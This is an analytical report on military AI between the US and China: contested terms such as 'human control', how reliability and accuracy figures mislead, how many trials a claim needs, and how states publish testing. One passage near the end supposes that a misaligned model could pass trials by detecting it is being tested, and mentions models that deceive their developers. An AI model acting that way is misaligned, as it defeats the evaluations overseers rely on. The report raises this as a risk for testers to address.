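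In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), Li Qiang, the military-law scholar who wrote the Chinese entry, suggests that lawyers could apply to AI systems, by analogy, two tests of whether a state controls an armed group. Under one test, "effective control", a state controls an act only if it directly ordered that act. By that standard, no state would have controlled the shot at the fishing rod. Li does not conclude that the boat's owner would escape responsibility, but a government looking for an excuse might argue that it would.

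The glossaries even differ on "transparency". The American team defines it as the extent to which people can get information about an AI system. The Chinese team adds that transparency must not harm national interests, so a Chinese official could promise transparency in this sense without committing to reveal anything sensitive.

### Confusion beyond the two capitals

Experts at a UN webinar on 7 May 2026 described similar problems among engineers, lawyers and diplomats. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs organised the webinar with South Korean support, and more than 160 people took part. *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI* (Richard, 2026) summarises the discussion.

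One problem is that the same word can have several meanings, as "accuracy", "reliability" and "predictability" do. Some panellists complained that parts of the AI community have given new meanings to established engineering terms, including "safety". Engineers tend to define a word narrowly enough to measure what it stands for, while lawyers and diplomats may deliberately leave room for interpretation. "Existential risk" usually refers to human extinction or something close to it, but the American glossary's definition would include an event that permanently harmed a fifth of the world's population.

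People also use different words for the same thing. What academics call a weapon with a "human in the loop" is roughly what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous. After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House said they had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Yet China's account, as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), referred to AI. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An officer who knew only that usage could assume that an agreement about "super intelligence" did not cover the AI on a patrol boat.

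Finally, governments can agree on a text and still dispute what it requires. The panellists saw this in multilateral negotiations, but the clearest examples come from what American and Chinese leaders have agreed about human control.

### Promises of human control

In November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Nuclear weapons are easy to identify, so it is fairly clear which weapons the statement covers. It is less clear where a "decision" begins. It must include the final order to launch, but before that order, software may judge whether missiles are on their way or choose which options a president sees. An article in War on the Rocks points out that AI used in early warning and command could make escalation more likely even if neither country lets a machine decide on launch. For example,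 a leader who had five minutes to act and only one assessment, written by software, would still formally be in control.

Supporters of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue take some credit for the statement. Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation, said the dialogue had already identified human control of nuclear launch as common ground. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps fund the dialogue, went further and traced the presidents' agreement to the "common glossary". The two glossaries had appeared less than three months before the statement, but that timing is weak evidence of influence, and the statement does not adopt either team's definition of control.

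Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who has taken part in the dialogue, and Melanie Sisson of Brookings published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) shortly before the September summit. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Jiang urged the two countries to adopt a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that they could not use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the idea. To agree on a definition, they would have to decide, among other things, whether an informed decision at launch is enough or whether someone must confirm each strike.

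When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they reached a broader but even less defined understanding. It did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The public knows of it mainly from a television interview with the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent gave more than one version. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which would apply even to a single shot from a patrol boat. He also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would apply only to large operations, and perhaps only to the moment they begin.

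If the narrower version is correct, the understanding does not cover the small incidents that rivals are most likely to misread. The Chinese account does not settle which version is correct. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump the countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

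TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough. The word "involved" describes both a general who approves a campaign and a technician who watches a screen while the software picks targets.

This matters because US doctrine is changing. Targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Under current practice, as the guidance describes it, a human initiates the action. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", which leaves open what counts as critical. The United States could field systems that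 people only monitor and believe it was keeping to the Shenzhen understanding, while Chinese officials who expected a human to confirm each strike would think the United States had violated it.

### What became of earlier glossaries

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, said that an earlier glossary of nuclear terms had encouraged the Chinese team. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) wrote it jointly and issued a first edition in 2015. Xiao, who dates the glossary to 2022, said it had taken ten years of difficult discussions. Unlike the AI glossaries, it is a single text that the governments approved.

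It showed that the five could agree on sensitive terms, and it gave the AI teams a precedent. It did not lead to a new arms control treaty among them, because unclear terms were never the main obstacle. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, and according to War on the Rocks, the great powers have little appetite for new agreements.

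American and Russian experts compiled an unofficial joint glossary for cyber security. The EastWest Institute, a think tank in New York, and Moscow State University published 20 agreed definitions in 2011 and another 20 in 2014. A basic difficulty was that Russian officials prefer the term "information security", which can include the content of messages as well as the safety of networks. In 2013 the two governments extended their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange messages about nuclear and missile activities, to cover cyber crises. Their agreement referred to "information and communications technologies", which avoided a choice between the American and Russian terms. President Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about election interference. The glossary may have helped the officials who negotiated the 2013 agreement, but the timing alone does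 not show that it did.

Lu Chuanying, a cyber security expert on the Chinese team, drew a more discouraging lesson from cyberspace. Lu said at the Brookings event that governments had spent a lot of time discussing "responsible" state behavior in cyberspace, but could not easily verify how other states behaved and ended up accusing each other of irresponsibility. Lu hoped that AI safety would be easier because it is more technical and nobody wants AI out of control. A shared definition would let both sides argue about the same conduct, but they would still need evidence of what a system had done.

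### The case for staying vague

Diplomats can fairly reply that governments accept sentences like the one from Lima because they are vague. Biden and Xi might have agreed on nothing if they had first needed to settle where a nuclear decision begins. Even a promise with undefined terms has some value, because an official in either country can cite it when a colleague proposes to automate a launch.

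A precise definition can also suit some situations badly. In 2016 the United States told the UN that its standard of "appropriate" human judgment was deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the circumstances. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for an officer to study each one. A single rule for that ship and for a drone hunting for one man in a crowded town would probably be too strict for the ship or too lax for the drone.

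These are good reasons to accept vague words in a statement of principle, but they are weaker when officials have to interpret a rival's shot. In the patrol boat example, an observer who thought misfires were common put the probability that a shot was ordered at 33%, while one who thought them rare put it at 91%. A Chinese officer could move from the first figure to the second just by hearing of the Shenzhen understanding and taking it to mean that a person confirms every shot. The American boat would be no less likely to misfire, but the officer would now tend to see an accidental shot as both an attack and a broken promise, so in this case having no promise would be safer than having one he misunderstood.

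Governments may also prefer vague wording because they plan to automate more and want a commitment that would still allow it. Precise wording can leave them the same room. A ban on only those weapons with all five of China's "unacceptable" traits would restrict most militaries very little, since few if any deployed weapons have them all.

Two governments can get round part of the problem with parallel definitions, where they keep a vague joint sentence and each explains how it interprets it, without having to accept the other's interpretation. Concrete cases would help more than further abstract terms. Panellists at the UN webinar wanted to break down terms such as "human oversight" by the task a system performs, where it operates and on what scale. In the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote crisis scenarios in which participants could not tell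 whether the country that had the accident was China or the United States. By working through them, the two teams found where they disagreed or misread each other. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war.

Washington and Beijing could each mark which of a dozen such cases the Shenzhen understanding forbids. The cases might include a patrol boat that returns fire, a ship's automatic missile defence, and an officer who approves a hundred targets in five minutes. Their answers would reveal almost nothing about how either country builds or tests these systems. But a government that had marked a case as forbidden would find it harder to field a system that works that way later, and this may deter both governments from the exercise more than the fear of giving away secrets.

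## What figures for safety, reliability and accuracy do and do not tell

A number can mislead in the same way as a word like "control", though it seems harder to misread. Suppose a navy tells its rival that its patrol boats are "99% reliable", meaning that 99 patrols in 100 end without a breakdown. The rival's analysts think it means that the boats behave as intended in 99 encounters out of 100, and so expect an unintended shot in the other one. By the earlier calculation, they will put the probability that someone ordered a given shot at 9%. If the boats fire unintentionally only once in 10,000 encounters, the correct probability is 91%. The analysts are therefore likely to dismiss a real attack as an accident, even though the navy told them nothing false.

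### One boat, five measures

A system can do well on any of the five properties below and badly on another.

| Property | Meaning | A boat that does well on it and still causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The probability that a system does what it should, for a stated time, under stated conditions | It fires at anything that comes within 200 metres, every time, because its designers specified that. |
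| Safety | Freedom from unacceptable harm | Its engine rarely starts, so it harms nobody and guards nothing. |
| Accuracy | The share of correct outputs on a particular test set | It makes few mistakes, but in all of them it takes a ferry for a warship. |
| Robustness | How well performance holds up when conditions differ from those of the test | It is right 60% of the time in sunshine, fog and darkness alike. |
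| Predictability | How well people can foresee what a system will do across the circumstances in which they will use it | Everyone knows that it takes fishing rods for rifles. |

A reliability figure needs a length of time. If breakdowns occur at a constant average rate λ, the probability of getting through a time *t* without one is

R(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*).

A boat that breaks down on average once every 1,000 hours has a 90% chance of completing a 100-hour patrol, but only a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-hour patrol. This calculation suits engines better than software, which does not wear out. Software usually fails because it encounters a situation it handles badly, so failures per encounter are more informative than failures per hour.

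Safety depends on how severe harm is as well as how often it happens. Accuracy ignores severity, since it is the number of correct outputs divided by the number of all outputs. Many AI safety tests also ignore severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. In 79% of them, the main or only result was a pass-fail rate. Only 36 distinguished more severe harm from less severe harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

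An accuracy figure also covers only the component tested. During the air strikes on Iran in 2026, a strike hit a school in Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that US forces had missed a note identifying the target as a school, and links the failure to ageing databases. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, put the civilian casualties at 160 and said it was still unclear whether AI had recommended the target. Even a program that recognised buildings perfectly would not have prevented the strike if the building's record was out of date.

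Errors can also pass from one component to the next. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026), which deals with self-driving vehicles, separates primary errors, which a component makes by itself, from propagated errors, which come from bad input. For example, a poor camera image can lead to an error in detecting an object and then to one about location. A system with four stages in a row, each right 95% of the time when its input is right, is right about 81% of the time if no stage can repair an earlier error.

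Predictability depends on who is predicting. A navy could measure it by describing 100 situations to some officers, asking them what the boat would do in each, and checking their answers in a simulator. Its own crews might get 95 right and foreign officers 40. The foreign officers' score matters more for avoiding misread incidents, and accuracy is no substitute for it. Richard records that a panellist at the UN webinar in May 2026 also warned against confusing accuracy with predictability.

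### Two false alarms in three

Suppose a state reports that its recognition software correctly identifies 99% of hostile vehicles and 99% of harmless ones. If 10,000 vehicles pass, 50 of them hostile, the software will on average correctly flag 99% of the hostile vehicles (49.5) and wrongly flag 1% of the 9,950 harmless ones (99.5). About two-thirds of those 149 alarms are false.

This is Bayes' rule again. If *p* is the share of vehicles that are hostile, *h* the share of hostile vehicles that the software flags and *f* the share of harmless vehicles that it flags, then

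P(hostile, given an alarm) = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on *p*, the share of vehicles that are hostile. If the developers test the software on a set of pictures in which half the vehicles are hostile, they can truthfully report that 99% of its alarms were correct. But if only 5 of the 10,000 vehicles on the road are hostile, 95% of the alarms will be false. The share of false alarms is therefore highest in peacetime, when hostile vehicles are rarest and an officer who believes a false alarm could start a war.

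The accuracy figure does not show any of this. A program that never flagged anything would classify 9,950 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, an accuracy of 99.5%, which is slightly higher than that of the working software.

Operators can also shift the balance between misses and false alarms, so two armies running identical software could publish very different error rates. Suppose operators set the software to flag a vehicle only when the evidence is stronger, so that it catches 90% of the hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the harmless ones. It now raises about 55 alarms, fewer than one in five of them false, but it misses 5 hostile vehicles, up from one at most.

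Yu and colleagues propose a similar correction for language models, multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse harmful requests by how often people make them. Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxic language. The scores differ by less than three percentage points, but after the correction, failures involving hate or toxic language are about six times as common as those about self-harm, partly because people make such requests more often.

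### How many trials a claim needs

Low failure rates take a lot of testing to establish. Suppose a navy wants to claim that its boats behave correctly in at least a share *R* of encounters. If the true share were exactly *R*, the probability of *n* independent trials without a failure would be *R* to the power *n*. The navy needs enough trials to bring this down to 1 − *C*, where *C* is the confidence it wants:

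*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

Demonstrating 99% reliability at 95% confidence takes 299 trials, and 99.9% takes 2,995, provided every trial succeeds. At 95% confidence, dividing 3 by the failure rate gives the approximate number of trials. A navy that wants to allow for one failure at 99% reliability needs 473 trials instead of 299.

Industrial safety engineers grade protective functions, such as an emergency stop, by safety integrity level (SIL). The failure limits below appear in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025), and the number of trials is calculated from the formula.

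| Level | Highest failure rate allowed | Trials without failure, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A foreign analyst learns rather little about the patrol boats from hearing that they passed 299 trials. The result supports a misfire rate below 1 in 100, but depending on where the rate falls within that limit, the probability that someone ordered a given shot could be 9% or 91%. To support a rate of 1 in 10,000, the navy would need nearly 30,000 trials. It could run most of them in a simulator, but it would then also need evidence that the simulator resembles conditions at sea.

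The 95% means that boats which fell short of the standard would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the boats meet the standard. A navy can get round the 5% limit by testing many versions and reporting only the one that passes. If it tests 20 substandard versions, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64%, so the analyst should ask how many versions the navy tested.

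The trials must also be independent. If engineers run 10 scenarios 30 times each in a simulator that always gives the same result for a given scenario, they record 300 successes but have only about as much evidence as 10 trials would give. Ten trials without a failure support a reliability of only 74%.

Independence is harder to achieve with AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps and use other software along the way. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pentagon launched a network of agents in June 2026 to scan intelligence and offer commanders options. Each step an agent takes becomes the input for the next, so a small early difference can change everything that follows. In one of the paper's examples, two staffs give the same problem to the same planning system and receive different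 plans, although neither has made a mistake. Neither staff could learn from an average score how much the plans vary.

### Why a good result expires

The formula is valid only if the next encounter resembles the trials. After a software update, the navy is operating a different version of the boat from the one it tested in its 2,995 trials. Engineers can sometimes show that a change to the radio cannot affect the gun. It is much harder to rule out side effects when they retrain a neural network, because retraining can alter its response to any input.

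A change of terrain can have the same effect even if the software doesn't change. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine a weapon trained on data from many climates but tested only in temperate Europe. It may do badly in the tropics. Repeated adjustment can make this worse because each round of tuning fits the system more closely to the test locations, so the weapon can fail even in an environment that its training data covered.

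An enemy who changes tactics is a worse problem, because they look for the failures. Suppose the recognition software misreads 1 paint pattern in 1,000. It will appear 99.9% reliable in random trials, but no number of these trials can rule out that it will fail every time once an enemy finds that pattern and paints it on every vehicle.

An Air Force experiment shows how sharply performance can drop and how the meaning of a figure can change in the retelling. In December 2021 the news site Defense One published *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, about an experimental target-recognition program that did well in perfect conditions and very badly after a subtle change. The headline gave its true success rate as about 25%. When Military Times retold the story in 2026, it described the 90% as the program's confidence in its own answers and the 25% as its accuracy "in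 real conditions", although Defense One had reported on a test. The program is too old to be a guide to current software, but figures exchanged between rival ministries can change meaning just as these did between American news sites.

A test result for an AI agent can stop being valid even if nobody has changed the system. Richard and colleagues describe a system that keeps track of ships from one watch to the next. It stores its own guesses alongside its sensor observations without marking which is which. After some weeks it may behave differently from the system that passed the test, but its version number is the same, so nothing prompts a new test. The navy could wipe or freeze the memory, but the system needs it to be useful.

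American, Chinese, Indian and European experts unofficially agreed, in a joint paper, to recommend looking for hazards again before a system moves to a new setting and whenever the setting changes significantly. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises the paper.

### What a foreign reader needs with the number

Many published figures on military AI are hard to interpret because they come with few details about what was measured and how. In a US Air Force exercise, AI tools wrote 10 plans of attack in about 8 seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to write 3, according to ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. That is 400 times as fast per plan, but the comparison ignores that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026)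 reports that US forces used AI to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. A foreign reader can learn from this how fast the system worked, but not how many of the targets were wrong. Critics also leave out such details. In the Democracy Now! interview, Khlaaf put the "baseline accuracy and reliability" of such AI at 30 to 60% without naming a task or a test.

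To interpret a figure, a foreign reader needs to know at least:

- the task, because, as *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues, software that sorts intelligence and software that recommends targets create different problems;
- the operating conditions, such as weather, terrain, traffic and enemy interference;
- the test data, including how many trials there were, where they came from and what share of the objects were hostile;
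- the definition of failure, for example whether aiming at a ferry without firing counts;
- the software version, and for agents the state of the memory;
- the human role, including how many boats each operator watched and whether the operator could overrule them.

A usable statement about the patrol boats might be that version 4.2, with one operator watching two boats, fired without an order in 0 of 3,000 simulated daytime encounters with fishing boats in calm water. This result supports the claim that the misfire rate in such encounters is below about 1 in 1,000. The rival can also see from the statement that nobody tested the boats at night, and can ask about that gap or exploit it.

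### Standards the two sides could borrow

Some common measures already exist. Khlaaf and West cite ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards, which defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Each state still has to decide what risk it will tolerate, so two navies could accept this definition and still approve boats with very different levels of risk.

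MIL-STD-882, the US military's standard for system safety, requires engineers to eliminate hazards where possible and otherwise reduce the risk. They grade each hazard by severity and probability, so a fault that could kill a crew has to be much rarer than one that breaks an antenna. A rival could use the same grades without revealing how its weapons work. But software has always been hard to grade this way, because past data seldom yield a probability of failure. The 2012 edition therefore also has engineers consider how much control the software has over a hazard, and do more rigorous work the more control it has.

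ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terms, defines reliability as consistent intended behavior and results. It leaves out the probability, time and conditions that engineers normally include, so an AI developer and a weapons engineer could each follow a recognized definition, both call the boat reliable, and mean different things. ISO/IEC TS 4213, which covers the measurement of classifiers, is more useful for the vehicles on the road because it separates the share of hostile objects that software detects from the share of its alarms that are correct.

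The high safety integrity levels (SILs) are the hardest to apply to machine learning. Engineers who build an emergency stop to SIL 4 can study its circuits and add backups, so they don't have to rely on 30,000 trials alone. They cannot yet analyse a large neural network in that way, so they depend much more on testing.

### Whether AI laboratories' tests can replace safety engineering

AI companies have developed their own methods of evaluation. They run benchmarks, try to provoke harmful outputs (called red-teaming) and sometimes write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. As armed forces adopt the companies' models, engineers disagree about whether these methods can replace the older ones.

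In traditional safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and a safety case then has to show that a particular system, in a particular use, stays within that limit. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies set the limits themselves, often in vague terms such as not causing a "large-scale catastrophe", and test a general model without a specific use in mind. They point out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. They also worry that officials will hear a familiar term like "safety case" and assume that the model has met military standards.

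*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 language models on 519 prompts drawn from the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations, and found systematic failures. These prompts are a better benchmark than a set of puzzles because they are much closer to military work. Still, a perfect score would show only that a model answers questions about the rules correctly. It would not show how often a tired officer accepts the model's bad advice, or what the model does when someone uses it to control a boat.

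Khlaaf and West weaken their case by saying that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, since current general-purpose models solve many problems that nobody had solved before. Their argument about specific uses still holds, because a model with that ability can still have an unknown failure rate in a foggy strait.

Others agree with much of the diagnosis but draw different conclusions. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They think AI companies could repair their safety cases by working the same way, and they sketch a safety case that covers models that deceive their developers. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends an engineering method for finding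 hazards in the interactions between a model and the system around it, such as an operator receiving a warning too late.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts more of the blame on the older methods. Classical safety cases rely on a complete specification, known ways of failing and a design that stays fixed after approval. Developers of modern AI discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, often have no agreed right answer to compare its outputs with, and may depend on a supplier who changes the model without notice. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), which approaches AI from the study of critical systems, also warns that existing assurance methods lack the theories needed to support adequate confidence in how AI will behave.

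Laboratory tests can also look for misalignment, which ordinary failure counts miss. CNAS (2026) distinguishes unreliability from misalignment, in which a system pursues objectives its developers did not intend, and warns that misalignment may get worse as systems become more capable. A misaligned model might pass 2,995 trials because it detected that it was being tested. Safety engineers would need a method other than running more trials to find this, and AI laboratories have more experience in looking for it.

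The two kinds of test therefore measure different things, and neither can replace the other. For the patrol boat, a rival mainly needs to know how often it fails in a particular kind of encounter, which a laboratory's general score does not show. If the boat runs on a general-purpose model, the rival also has reason to ask what the laboratory found when it looked for misalignment.

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how an agent-based command system will behave. They think militaries could support narrower claims, such as claims about a limited mission, once the methods mature. They ran no experiments, and their sources were public and mostly American, British or from NATO, so classified programmes may do better. To handle the remaining uncertainty, they suggest giving each test result an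 expiry condition and naming someone responsible for it. A navy could send its rival the expiry condition along with the figure, so that foreign officers would know when to stop relying on the figure.

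## Publishing how military AI is tested

A navy that wants a rival to believe its failure figure has to reveal something about how it tests, because the rival will want to know where the figure came from. The table shows five steps for the patrol boat, roughly in order from least to most revealing.

| Step | What the navy would do |
|---|---|
| Say that testing matters | Its minister announces that no boat will go to sea untested. |
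| Describe the process | It publishes the stages of testing and names the officials who must approve a boat. |
| Agree common standards | It agrees with other navies on how to test, for example that every software update calls for new trials. |
| Release results | It reports that version 4.2 fired without an order in 0 of 3,000 simulated encounters. |
| Let outsiders watch | It invites foreign officers to observe some of the trials. |

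### What each step gives away

A rival learns nothing about the boat from the minister's announcement. It also offers little reassurance, because a minister whose navy had tested nothing could say the same. Marijan (2025) describes such a case in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a study for the Canadian think tank CIGI. Israel denied that its AI systems in Gaza select targets without human involvement, but it released little about how they work, and its critics were not satisfied. CNAS expects such statements to be more credible when a government also invests heavily in its testing institutions.

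A published process gives a rival more to examine. If the rules require trials against an enemy who jams the boat's radio, the rival learns that the navy has thought about jamming, though not whether the boat can cope with it. If the rules don't mention software updates, the rival can ask why. CNAS compares this step to US policy on legal reviews of new weapons. The United States urges other countries to carry out these reviews but does not share its own. Even so, Marijan finds that governments are uneasy about how much testing detail to share. One reason is that a rival could copy a good process and build better weapons.

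Common standards reveal even less about any particular boat than a published process does, although agreeing on them takes more diplomacy. The fullest attempt so far is the list of 22 model practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed in December 2024, after nearly two years of Track II talks. In its summary, CNAS includes these recommendations:

- Test data should come from conditions as close as possible to those of real use.
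- Test plans should specify how much testing will happen in simulators and how engineers will check the simulators, especially where an enemy is likely to deceive the system.
- Testers should examine the whole system, including the people who work with it, as well as its components.
- States should publish "aspects of their processes and approaches" to testing.
- Until they have more experience, states should follow the precautionary principle, which means pausing to review a new system whose effects are unknown or disputed.

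Foreign analysts can use the list as a set of questions to ask any navy, and a Chinese officer cannot easily dismiss it as an American invention. But it is not binding on any government, and a state could follow the recommendation while publishing only the least informative "aspects" of its process. The US and Chinese governments now also plan to exchange testing practices officially.

Three CNAS researchers argue in Breaking Defense's *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards* that Washington should lead in this area because it can shape how armies around the world adopt AI by sharing good practice. Marijan cites research finding that powerful states often promote transparency for their own strategic purposes. A rival that suspects such a motive may resist a standard even when it has no technical objection.

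Test results are much more useful to a rival. An observer needs them to judge whether someone ordered a shot, but they also show where the boat is weak. Marijan warns that too much openness about how a system works could help someone corrupt its data or interfere with it. Still, the Pentagon's operational test office has for decades issued a public annual report that names weapons that performed badly.

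Observers at a trial can learn things that no table of results contains, such as how far away the boat detects a vessel and how quickly it turns. The visit is less reassuring if the host chooses the trials, since it can rehearse 50 easy ones. Suppose instead that the visitors pick 59 of the navy's 3,000 recorded simulations at random and have them run again, in a simulator that gives the same result each time. If the navy had invented 5% of its records, the visitors would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one fake. But if it had falsified only 10 records to hide stray shots, and the other 2,990 were honest, they would have about an 18% chance of catching one. Spot checks can therefore expose widespread fraud but are likely to miss a few hidden failures, which matter a great deal for the patrol boat.

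Marijan would like a reputable third party to evaluate military AI but thinks this is unlikely in the near term. She distinguishes internal transparency, which lets a military's own people understand and check a system, from external transparency towards other states and the public. Governments readily promise internal transparency. External transparency requires it, because a ministry that keeps poor records of its trials has little to show anyone else.

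### What governments have published

The United States has published more than its rivals. Its main text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which calls for realistic trials against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that cannot complete its attack within the limits its commander set must stop or get input from an operator. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, weapons must also be "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" and must be tested again after any change in how they operate, for instance through machine learning.

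Some weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research must also approve before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for "urgent military need".

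The United States has described how it reviews autonomous weapons but has not released the results. A Chinese officer who reads Directive 3000.09 can conclude that an American patrol boat that chooses its own targets should have been reviewed, but cannot find out whether it was, whether it needed a waiver, or what the reviewers thought. When a reporter asked about particular weapons in 2023, the Pentagon replied that it could not comment on any of them (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

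A foreign reader may not find the process reassuring. The 2023 edition added a flowchart and a working group to guide projects through the review, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense he thought the changes were meant to give commanders and project managers a green light. A clear procedure can make testing more orderly, but it can also speed up the arrival of new weapons.

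Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own rules, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. They require teams to test AI throughout its life, and each major branch of the ministry to name a senior officer responsible for the use of AI. The rules apply to all AI, whereas Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, so a British program that only recommended targets would be covered. Like the American directive, they describe what officials should do but include no information on how any system performed.

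States that endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration promise "appropriate and rigorous testing" of military AI within well-defined uses and throughout its life. If a system keeps learning after deployment, they should check that its safety features have not degraded. But measure F, the declaration's main passage on transparency, calls only for methods, data and documentation to be transparent to a state's own "relevant defense personnel", as Marijan points out. Canada and Portugal led a working group that was supposed to turn such commitments into detailed practice, but the whole process stopped in 2025.

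China and Russia have published principles for military AI but little about how they test it. In a 2021 position paper, China called for prudence and restraint in military uses of AI. In early 2022 its state media announced new rules on testing military equipment of all kinds, but summarised them instead of printing them in full. Russia has told other governments that its defence ministry adopted a "concept" for weapons with AI in 2022. Neither country has published an equivalent of the American review procedure, so a foreign analyst cannot say which officials would have to approve a Chinese or Russian patrol boat. Chinese experts contributed to the 22 model practices, which shows what testing some specialists in China favour but not what the Chinese navy does.

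### Do American rules still describe American practice?

Since 2025, the Pentagon has weakened several of the institutions that its published rules depend on. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests of whether major weapons work in realistic combat conditions. The office would shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). It also lost its authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a news report that put the cut to the office's budget at 80%.

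Hegseth's order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justifies the cuts on the grounds that redundant and non-essential work slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). The armed services still run their own trials, and former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. The office also covers far more than AI. Even so, foreign officers now have less reason to assume that someone outside the navy has checked the navy's results.

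The office that promotes responsible AI is in worse shape. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a review titled *Artificial Intelligence*. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that only 3 of the 10 authorised posts in the responsible AI division were filled at that point, and that 29 of 64 planned measures were still incomplete by April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

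GAO also surveyed officials from 10 AI projects about six tenets for responsible AI that the Pentagon issued in 2021. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow them. But four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of hundreds are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Requirements that do not align with the tenets may still include good testing. The answers about monitoring are more troubling for a foreign reader, because a failure rate measured before deployment is of little use if nobody checks whether it still holds.

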